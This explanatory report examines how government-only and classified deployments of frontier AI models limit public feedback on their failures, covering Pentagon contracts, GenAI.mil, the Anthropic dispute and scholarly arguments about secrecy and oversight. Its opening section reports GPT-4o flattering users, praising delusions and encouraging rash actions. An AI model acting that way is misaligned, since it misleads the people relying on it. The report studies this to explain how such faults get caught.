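# Government-only and classified use of frontier AI models as deployment without public feedback

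## Public feedback, internal use and classified networks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Government agencies, mainly in defense and intelligence, use them through government-only products or on classified networks, which are open only to people with a security clearance. In the United States, this use has grown quickly since 2024. By May 2026, the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks.

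AI models invent facts, misread instructions and agree with people who are wrong, wherever they are used. When a product is public, many of these faults come to light because large numbers of people use it and complain openly, and the developer then fixes some of them. It is hard to judge whether anything similar happens in government-only use without first understanding how it happens with public products.

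### How a public chatbot gets repaired

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fuller account, reports that the model also encouraged them when they were angry or about to do something rash. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT that month, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

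Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). A few of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and decided to launch.

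VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea, including delusions, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called the fault "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

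Public feedback often also involves other people reproducing the fault and regulators stepping in. Anyone could open ChatGPT and type in the same question, so a skeptic could check a stranger's screenshot in a minute. Researchers check more carefully, running a prompt many times and varying the wording to find out how often the fault appears and whether rival models share it. A regulator can demand records or order a change if a developer is slow to act. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o within five days of launch, probably too fast for any regulator to matter.

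In the last step, others learn from the case. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement thin. Three days later, OpenAI published its long account, which described how it trains and tests its updates. Willison compared this account to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, treat behavioral faults as a reason to block a launch, and publish known limitations even for small updates. Other developers could read this and check their own models for the same fault.

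The record doesn't clearly show that public outcry led OpenAI to roll back the ChatGPT update. OpenAI listed user feedback among several internal signals and did not say how much each one counted, so its private monitoring might have led to the same rollback without any news coverage. The outcry more plausibly influenced OpenAI's second, fuller explanation, which came after critics had complained about the first. User feedback also helped cause the problem, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people tend to reward a model that agrees with them.

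A *feedback channel* is any route by which a failure becomes known to someone who can correct it. The thumbs-down button, for example, sends a user's complaint to OpenAI and no one else. *Public feedback* is information about a model's failures that reaches people outside both the developer and the customer and can lead to a correction. Examples include widely shared screenshots, research papers and newspaper reports.

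### Internal use

*Internal use* is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the company, before or without releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines "internal deployment" in nearly the same way, as making a system available exclusively to the organization that develops it. One of its early examples is Google, which by 2024 was using AI systems to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

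Suppose OpenAI had released the flattering model only to its own staff. An employee could still have noticed the fault and told the people who trained the model and hold its logs, so the repair might even have come sooner. But nobody would have posted screenshots, and outside researchers would have had no accounts with which to reproduce the fault. Reporters and regulators would have heard of it only through a leak or a disclosure. Other developers would have learned nothing unless the company chose to publish, for instance in a system card, a developer's report on a model's test results and known faults.

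Problems also become harder to notice. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A few thousand employees who use a model mainly to write code would be unlikely to reveal that kind of use.

Stix and colleagues conclude that the research community knows and understands such systems least. They think it plausible that companies run them with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but note that there is no public evidence either way. The same lack of public evidence makes classified use hard to assess.

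Under Stix and colleagues' definition, a model on a Pentagon network is not internally deployed, because the customer is a separate organization. Comparing the two settings is therefore an analogy, based on who finds out when something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues come close to making this analogy in a note on the possibility that AI companies merge with government projects. They otherwise leave that possibility aside, but they expect many of the concerns about internal deployment to stay the same.

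### Government-only products and classified networks

A *government-only offering* is a product or model version that only government customers can use. The term describes the customer and leaves open whether the work is secret. An example is the custom ChatGPT that OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported at the end of August that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. Some companies also alter the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Gov is a *government variant*, a model whose training or safeguards the company has changed for government customers. (Safeguards are the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters and monitors that it runs around it.)

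A *classified network* is a government computer network approved for secret information and closed to people without clearance. The Pentagon sorts the cloud services it rents by *Impact Level*. DISA, the agency that approves these services, lists four levels in its rulebook, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Level 2 is for public or low-sensitivity data, and its users may share a cloud with ordinary companies and the public. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 is for information classified up to "secret", the grade below "top secret". For anything higher, DISA refers to services offered by the intelligence community. Companies and officials also speak of a Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

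An Impact Level reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, tampered with it or cut off access to it. Approval at Level 6 covers the security of the service that holds the data, not the accuracy of a chatbot running there.

Level 6 is closed in a fairly literal sense. The provider must build it on equipment dedicated to the purpose and separate from the rest of its business. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a self-contained environment connected only to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret communications. That holds even for the controls with which administrators manage the service, and in Microsoft's case the people who operate it are US citizens with clearances. DISA still expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the same provider sells commercially. (That expectation concerns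 the cloud. Whether the AI model inside matches the public one is a separate matter.)

Two systems have an *air gap* between them when they have no physical connection and data is moved between them only manually, under human control, according to the official definition reproduced in the glossary of CISA (2020), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Vendors use "air-gapped" more loosely, for systems physically or logically cut off from the public internet. Palmer (2025), a Google executive, announced Level 6 authorization for one such product, a version of Google's cloud that includes an air-gapped appliance. In either sense, an air gap prevents automatic transfers but allows controlled ones, so someone with permission can move an error report out and a repaired model in.

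The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. It does not by itself grant access, because the person must also need the particular information for their work. AI companies employ cleared staff who may work on a classified deployment, but such an employee could still have no right to read the conversation in which a model failed.

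Government-only AI tools are used in very different workplaces. GenAI.mil is secure but unclassified, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure in September, citing a senior Pentagon official. With so many users, complaints become public. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that service members doubt the platform does much beyond office chores and that officials worry about invented facts and mishandled sensitive data. A tool on a top-secret network, by contrast, might be used by only a dozen analysts. They would do similar work, and the law would forbid them to show outsiders what they saw. We can therefore learn rather little about one of these tools from a finding about the other.

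The boundary between them may also change. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying in summer 2026 that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

### Three questions about a failure

Arguments about secrecy and AI often treat three questions as one: whether the public learns of a failure, whether the developer learns of it, and whether anyone corrects it. Any of these can happen without the others. With GPT-4o all three eventually happened, but OpenAI's own testers had sensed before launch that something was wrong, so the developer knew in a weak sense and released the model anyway.

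The imagined analysts show how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that one of them catches the model swapping two columns in a table of secret figures. She cannot post the output, so the public does not learn of it. She tells her help desk, and what happens next depends on arrangements that vary from one deployment to another:

- The help desk warns the other analysts not to trust the model with tables. That is a correction of a sort, and the developer never hears of the fault.
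- A cleared employee of the company writes an unclassified summary ("swaps columns when a header spans two of them"). Engineers without clearances reproduce the fault with harmless numbers and repair it. The developer has learned, and the public still has not.
- Users of the public version complain about the same fault, the developer repairs it for them, and the repair reaches the classified copy with the next update. The model gets better although nobody outside the agency ever heard of the analyst's case.
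- The analyst shrugs and fixes the table by hand. Nothing else happens.

The third route works only if the classified copy resembles the public model and somebody updates it. The second needs someone with the clearance and standing to pass a summary out. Secrecy toward the public therefore does not determine whether a model gets repaired, and a private channel to the developer does not replace everything that outsiders do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that secrecy removes a source of correction. How much it removes depends on which of these routes exist in practice.

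It is hard to tell from public evidence whether government-only and classified use recreates the conditions of internal laboratory use, in which a powerful system does real work before the public has access to it, or without the public ever getting access. There is almost no public record of how frontier models have failed on classified networks or what happened after each failure. The lack of reports doesn't show that the models work well, because outsiders would also hear nothing if they failed in secret.

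The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Company announcements and agency documents show what a customer bought or a vendor promised, but little about how the product behaved. A theoretical argument can explain why closed use should go worse without showing that it does. Statements in court carry penalties for lying but come from parties who want to win. A statute or contract establishes who must report a failure, but not whether anyone did. Reported cases reach the press because they were dramatic or leaked, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Experiments are the most exact, but researchers run them on models they can access, which are mostly public. Official testers and the laboratories themselves see more than anyone else but publish only part of it. Each kind of evidence should therefore be used only for claims it can support, so that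 a vendor's promise is not mistaken for a measured result. Most of the material is American because the United States has put more of it on the public record than other countries.

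## What has been supplied to national security agencies

### The first classified deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft launched a service for US intelligence agencies that ran a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no connection to the internet. Fortune (2024) reported a senior executive's claim that no major language model had run in complete isolation before. The agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified material they collect, but an ordinary chatbot runs in a vendor's cloud, where secrets might leak or hackers might steal them. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told Bloomberg that only the US government could reach the network. Quartz (2024) quotes his worry that a model that learned from users' questions might later reveal secrets, so Microsoft chose to give up this source of improvement, which public chatbots have.

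Anthropic's Claude followed in November 2024 through two partners. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services, offered Claude inside its platform, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud. Anthropic later wrote that Palantir's customers had Claude in their "mission workflows on classified networks", where it helped them analyze large amounts of complex data. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include anything from translating a cable to choosing a target.

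Press accounts often treat Anthropic as the first AI company on classified networks. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), for example, reports that in February 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became the second to win approval for classified settings. Microsoft's service offering OpenAI's model is older, so these accounts presumably leave out OpenAI because Microsoft supplied the model.

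### Products for government only

ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, differed from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in where it ran. An agency could install it in its own Microsoft cloud and manage the security itself.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of modified Claude models built only for US national security customers. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Agencies had already started using the models before the public first heard of them.

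Anthropic said Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified information. The company also said the model is better at interpreting intelligence and defense documents and complex cybersecurity data, and more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to these agencies.

Only the change in refusals clearly loosens a safeguard. It makes sense for these customers, because analysts with clearances routinely handle documents marked secret, while such a document in a public chat is probably a leak. But loosening one kind of refusal can affect others, and Anthropic's announcement contained no figures on how much less often the models refuse or what else they became willing to do. The company said only that the models had gone through the same safety testing as all its Claude models.

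Anthropic also said it built Claude Gov based on direct feedback from government customers. This is modest evidence that classified users can pass information to a developer. But the feedback concerned what customers wanted from a product, and a request for better language skills is easier to send in an unclassified email than the details of a faulty analysis.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. That figure is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may have paid less. Anthropic's contract was a two-year "other transaction agreement", a type of deal that agencies use for prototypes and that is exempt from most of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic agreed to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data (trained further on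 a narrower set of examples) and to exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department. If that exchange took place, it was a private feedback channel.

Anthropic had announced a week earlier that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. The company said research in nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science would benefit.

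### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its entire workforce of about three million on December 9, 2025. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the purpose was to create an "AI-first" workforce. In a message quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and start using it immediately.

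The first tool on GenAI.mil was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's chatbot cleared for Impact Level 5. It can check its answers against Google Search. Officials claimed that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning invented facts, but gave no measurements. The link to a public search engine also distinguishes GenAI.mil from Microsoft's isolated 2024 service.

More than a million people had used the platform by February 9, 2026, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The count was over 1.3 million on May 1. The department reported 1.7 million on August 31, when it launched xAI's Grok model there. These totals include anyone who logged in once and never came back. Graham's September figure of more than two million users in a single week is a better measure of use because it counts people who were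 active at the time. If the August and September figures are both right, at least 300,000 people joined within weeks.

The average user made little use of it, at least until the spring. In May the Pentagon reported "tens of millions" of prompts over nearly five months. A total of 20 million would be about 15 per person for the whole period, and even 99 million would be about 76, or fewer than four a week. The weekly rate for people with accounts was somewhat higher, since some joined late. The Pentagon also counted hundreds of thousands of "agents", programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, but didn't say what they did.

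The Pentagon deployed new products much later than it had planned. It signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025, expecting to deploy Grok in early 2026, and announced ChatGPT in February. Both went live on August 31, as Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also promised Claude, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

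A product can also change between its announcement and its launch. In December, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* said users would get live information from the social network X. The August launch announcement does not mention this feature.

A former defense official told Tucker that some of the preparation was "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The account includes no check on whether the model's answers are correct, though the Pentagon may well test that separately.

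The proposed uses are mostly office work. OpenAI listed summaries of policy documents, contracting materials, internal reports and compliance checklists. One of its officials suggested to Tucker that planners might use ChatGPT Mil for disaster response and logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Officials on both sides said they didn't want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat.

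What users type stays inside the government environment. Fortune (2026) reported that this data will not be used to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI itself promises only not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models", which would still allow it to train a model made only for the government. Either way, a soldier's conversation with ChatGPT Mil will not help correct the public ChatGPT through training, as an ordinary user's might.

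### Agreements for classified networks

Of the companies the Pentagon had lined up for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic had its models in classified workflows before 2026. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in late February 2026, and OpenAI followed on February 28. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and Oracle joined them a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026).

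The final list of companies in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* consists of SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. All eight would provide resources to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said this would help its forces combine data, understand situations and make decisions.

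The eight agreements may involve fewer than eight new models. In a television interview that day, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, distinguished companies with proprietary models from open-source suppliers and from "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". Infrastructure companies can host a model that another company trained, as Microsoft did with GPT-4.

It is also unclear how many of the eight firms could start work. Pentagon spokespeople did not reply when DefenseScoop asked whether all of them already had full authorization for classified networks. On the unclassified platform, ChatGPT took nearly seven months to go from announcement to launch, and Grok took about eight. The May agreements are therefore weak evidence about what was running on classified networks in May.

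In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren similarly complained that the department had told Congress and the public nothing of substance about the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and an account of how the Pentagon decides which model to use for which job. Warren also opposes the deals on other grounds, but this complaint is easy to check against the announcement, which runs to five paragraphs and gives no contract terms.

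Better evidence of use came in September, when Michael told reporters that military users of Maven, a Palantir-operated platform for intelligence and other data, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but his remark at least indicates that people were using ChatGPT and Grok there.

### The move off Anthropic

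On February 27, 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contractual limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Replacing Claude was difficult because it was part of Maven, which analysts use to organize satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two weeks after the deadline, Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. It isn't clear whether the 90% is a share of systems, users or the amount of work, and these might give quite different figures.

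On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, in research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Their account, reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also describes Claude as embedded in Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement of "months ago".

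Michael spoke on the record but had reason to make the transition look smooth. The BBC's sources included former defense officials and contractors, most of whom readers can't identify. Both accounts could be roughly right if most Maven users had switched while some kept access to Claude. Because the accounts disagree, outsiders can't tell which company's model was helping with intelligence work during a war in September 2026, and if an error from that month became public, it might be hard to say whose model had made it.

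The courts have so far left the Pentagon's decision in place. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic against wider federal restrictions. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own supply chain risk designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and on November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

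The Pentagon's statement covers only the Pentagon. It is unclear whether any agency outside the department, such as the CIA, still runs Claude Gov.

### Distance from the public product

Public complaints about a model can help to repair a classified copy of it, as with the swapped columns, but they help less the more the government's model differs from the public one. The offerings so far, and one that is only planned, can be ordered by how much they differ from the public models.

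1. The public model in a government cloud. ChatGPT Gov is the clearest example.
2. The same model on a classified network. Anthropic's 2024 arrangement with Palantir fits best, since it covered Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which the public could also use.
3. A variant with changed training or safeguards. Claude Gov is the one well-documented case.
4. A model trained on classified data. There is no publicly known example, but in March 2026 the press reported a Pentagon plan to let AI companies do this.
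5. A model or capability that the developer has never released to the public. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, is the most likely example, but the evidence is thin.

Some products are hard to classify. Grok for Government probably belongs with ChatGPT Gov, since the features the Pentagon advertises, such as the choice between Auto, Fast and Expert modes, are familiar from the public Grok. ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. OpenAI calls it a custom version, with safeguards "at the model and platform level". A defense official told Tucker that engineers had made it "separate from the commercial model". The rest of his remark suggests that he meant a separate copy on separate servers, but he could also have meant a model with different training. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" without explaining the tuning.

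A copy on a classified network may also unintentionally come to differ from the public model. If somebody had installed the flattering version of GPT-4o on an air-gapped network before OpenAI withdrew it, it would have stayed there until somebody replaced it with the older version.

Training on classified data would be a much bigger step. In its 2025 contract, Anthropic had already agreed to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, but it did not say in its announcement whether any of that data was classified. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, so the government would probably have to classify any model trained on classified data. The public and most of the developer's own engineers could then never try the model, and those engineers would have to rely on colleagues with security clearances to find its faults.

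Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organizations. One of the BBC's unnamed sources said that Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". The BBC did not specify which Mythos model they used, or which offices or networks had it. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That interest could mean that the Pentagon was using Mythos or that it wanted access it did not have.

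If the BBC's source is right, this is the closest known parallel to a laboratory's use of its own unreleased model. The parallel is imperfect because the other organizations with access could find and report faults. Even less is known about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI restricts the model's most powerful cyber capabilities, and there is no public confirmation of whether any US national security agency can use them.

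Reflection is an odd case. When Warren wrote her letter in July, the company had not publicly released any AI model, yet it already had an agreement for the Pentagon's most secret networks. Had it deployed a model there at that point, the first outside users would have been people with security clearances. (It may simply have had nothing ready to deploy.)

### What the announcements leave out

In February the Pentagon cited GenAI.mil's "100% uptime" as evidence of its "proven reliability". Uptime measures whether people can reach the service, not whether its answers are correct.

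Most of the task descriptions are suggestions from the seller or the buyer about what people might do with a product. The public depends on people like the BBC's sources to learn about actual tasks on classified networks. Those sources described Claude helping to identify potential targets and officials using the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. User counts have been published for GenAI.mil but not for classified networks, so we don't know even roughly how many people used Claude there.

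The Pentagon's announcements also omit model versions. They name ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and each name has covered many models with different faults. A researcher who finds a flaw in one version of the public ChatGPT therefore can't tell from these documents whether ChatGPT Mil runs that version, and might warn people whose system doesn't have the flaw.

Press releases rarely describe failures, and none of these announcements does. Warren, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, asked in the last question of her letter what testing the department does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

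## The argument that secrecy removes a source of correction

The Pentagon's announcements leave out failures, which would matter little if agencies and their suppliers could find and fix every fault on their own. The best-known theory of how people correct AI's failures comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay about civilian life by Narayanan and Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades and people to keep control of it largely by the means that made earlier technologies safer.

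### How civilian failures get corrected

One of those means is slow adoption, since hospitals, banks and courts hesitate to hand serious decisions to software they cannot fully test. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

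They also expect that any system will have to perform well on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Markets also help, because AI that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its license. When companies can push the cost of accidents onto other people, Narayanan and Kapoor want the state to make the companies pay, as it eventually did with garment factories, meatpacking plants and steamboats. They think liability can also help somewhat, though it is often hard to prove what caused a harm.

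These correctives sometimes fail. Critics blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many problems, but researchers still dispute which ones the algorithms cause, and the companies have lost little business over the criticism. Customers, plaintiffs and regulators can act only if they learn of a failure and can connect it with a product. That is easier after a car crash, because everybody knows who made the car. Slow adoption depends less on outsiders, because a cautious organization can hold back after its own bad experience.

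Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics" that need deeper study. They therefore make no claim about whether these correctives work on a classified network.

They have since written about more closely related questions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Both sides agreed that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret, because secrecy would hinder oversight, and they wanted the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. But the statement is about AI companies. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published two posts on independent testing and government restrictions on AI companies in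 *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. None of these pieces is the deeper study that they said military AI needed.

### Sullivan's reply

Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in a personal capacity, addressed the excluded case of military AI in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (March 2026). The paper argues that the usual correctives are weak in armed forces and that some have the opposite effect.

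He first argues that armies have a stronger incentive than hospitals to adopt AI early. A hospital loses little by waiting a year for a better sepsis tool, but an army that waits may face an enemy that adopted AI sooner. Commanders therefore prepare for the worst case and adopt early, and the Pentagon's current AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Much of the harm and wasted spending also falls on other people. Taxpayers fund weapons that never work, and civilians die in strikes. Sullivan writes that two AI systems, Lavender and Habsora, helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. International law weighs expected civilian harm strike by strike, so even if every target were lawful, total deaths could rise greatly without any single strike breaking the rule. Unlike dissatisfied customers, the civilians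 at risk cannot switch to another supplier.

The argument is less convincing for analysis and office work, which make up much of the known use of language models. A wrong intelligence summary can get the soldiers who rely on it killed, so an army has its own strong reason to want accurate ones.

Sullivan's argument about opacity applies more directly. He points out that a judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, but in war often nobody finds out what was true. He cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects) as a recurring problem. Those figures predate language models, so they describe the people who would have to catch a model's mistakes, not the model's mistakes. Institutions also reward officers who report success. If a case reaches court,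 the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out.

He overstates the speed of adoption when he says military AI is "in a full sprint". A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose author has served as an Army aviation officer, describes barriers that will slow the US military's adoption of AI, with autonomous drones as its main case. The months of delay on GenAI.mil and its users' few prompts a week also suggest slower adoption. But according to the same paper, AI already plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, where language models are most useful, so slow adoption probably offers the least protection there.

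A good record on easy tasks does not necessarily carry over to war either. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that because war is rare and unpredictable, AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. An agency could watch a model summarize reports correctly for two years and still learn little about how it would handle the first week of an invasion.

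One of Sullivan's examples suggests that a developer can learn quickly without the public. Under a program called Test in Ukraine, foreign companies try out weapons at the front and get performance data and expert comments almost at once. Sullivan's complaint is that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians pay for the failures. Still, the feedback reaches the people who can fix the product. (It helps that a drone's crew can usually see when it misses. A summary that leaves out one important sentence is much easier to overlook.)

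### Overseers and standards

Secret programs have always had some overseers with clearances, such as congressional committees, agency lawyers and inspectors general. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) argues that AI makes their work harder. The title refers to an AI system whose reasoning people can't easily follow, inside a state that keeps its decisions secret. A review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), explains that government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model. Members of Congress may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

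For ordinary errors, the state's secrecy is a bigger obstacle to correction than the model's opacity. Users caught GPT-4o flattering them just by reading its answers, without understanding how it worked inside, but outsiders can't read a model's answers on a classified network. The model's opacity matters when somebody has to explain why it failed or judge whether it will fail again, and an inspector with a clearance may not be much better able to do this than anyone else.

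According to Patel, Deeks also describes two cases in which public pushback led agencies to change their plans for AI. These cases show that outsiders can correct a national security agency when they know what it plans to do. But we can't infer from two cases how many other plans would have changed if they had become public.

A complaint leads to a repair only if somebody decides the fault is serious enough. Engineers call the level of risk above which someone must act a risk threshold. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast today's debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and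 let society decide which are acceptable.

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, say that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over that decision for military AI. They accuse these groups of using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. They argue mostly from the history of safety engineering and do not measure how often any military system fails. They also reject judging AI against human performance, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An agency that has to choose between a model and an overworked analyst will probably compare the two anyway.

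The point about thresholds matters especially for secret use. If there were a published limit on, say, how often a model may misidentify a vehicle, a tester with a clearance could report that a product had failed without revealing anything else. Without a published limit, the buyer and the seller can decide privately what counts as good enough.

### How many users it takes

Part of the case against secrecy is that more users should find more faults. Suppose a model has a rare fault, and each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it within a year. The chance that at least one of *n* users exposes it that year is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ. This is about 1% for 1,000 users, 50% for roughly 69,000, and 99.995% for a million, of whom ten would expose the fault on average.

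Independence here means that one user exposing the fault does not change the probability that another will. Real users are less independent, because colleagues take the same training course, fill in the same forms and copy each other's prompts. In an extreme case, the million users work in 1,000 offices, and everyone in an office asks the same questions, so they all expose the fault or all miss it. The million users then count as only 1,000, and the chance that anyone exposes the fault falls from near certainty to 1%. A platform with two million users writing similar memos may therefore expose fewer faults than its size suggests.

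In the small group of 1,000 users, the chance that at least one makes the discovery is at most 1%, the sum of their individual chances, even if their discoveries are correlated.

Expertise can make up for having fewer users. To expose a fault, a user has to meet it, notice it and report it. A user's 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a fault might combine a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting it, a 1 in 10 chance of then noticing it and a 1 in 10 chance of reporting it. If 1,000 trained analysts meet the fault just as rarely, but half of those who meet it notice it and half of those who notice it report it, together they have about a 22% chance of exposing it. If their work also brings them to the fault ten times as often, because it appears mainly in the kind of table they use, the chance rises to about 92%.

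This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If only one analyst in a hundred reports what she notices, because nobody wants to be the person who says the new system is wrong, the 92% chance falls to about 5%. If only a dozen analysts use the model, the chance is just 3% even at the higher reporting rate. The chance on a real classified network depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for and how freely they complain, and outsiders know little about any of these.

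### Testing the argument

Secrecy can leave a fault uncorrected only if wide use is needed to reveal it or the insiders who encounter it don't report it. Even then, testers, engineers with clearances or inspectors might catch it.

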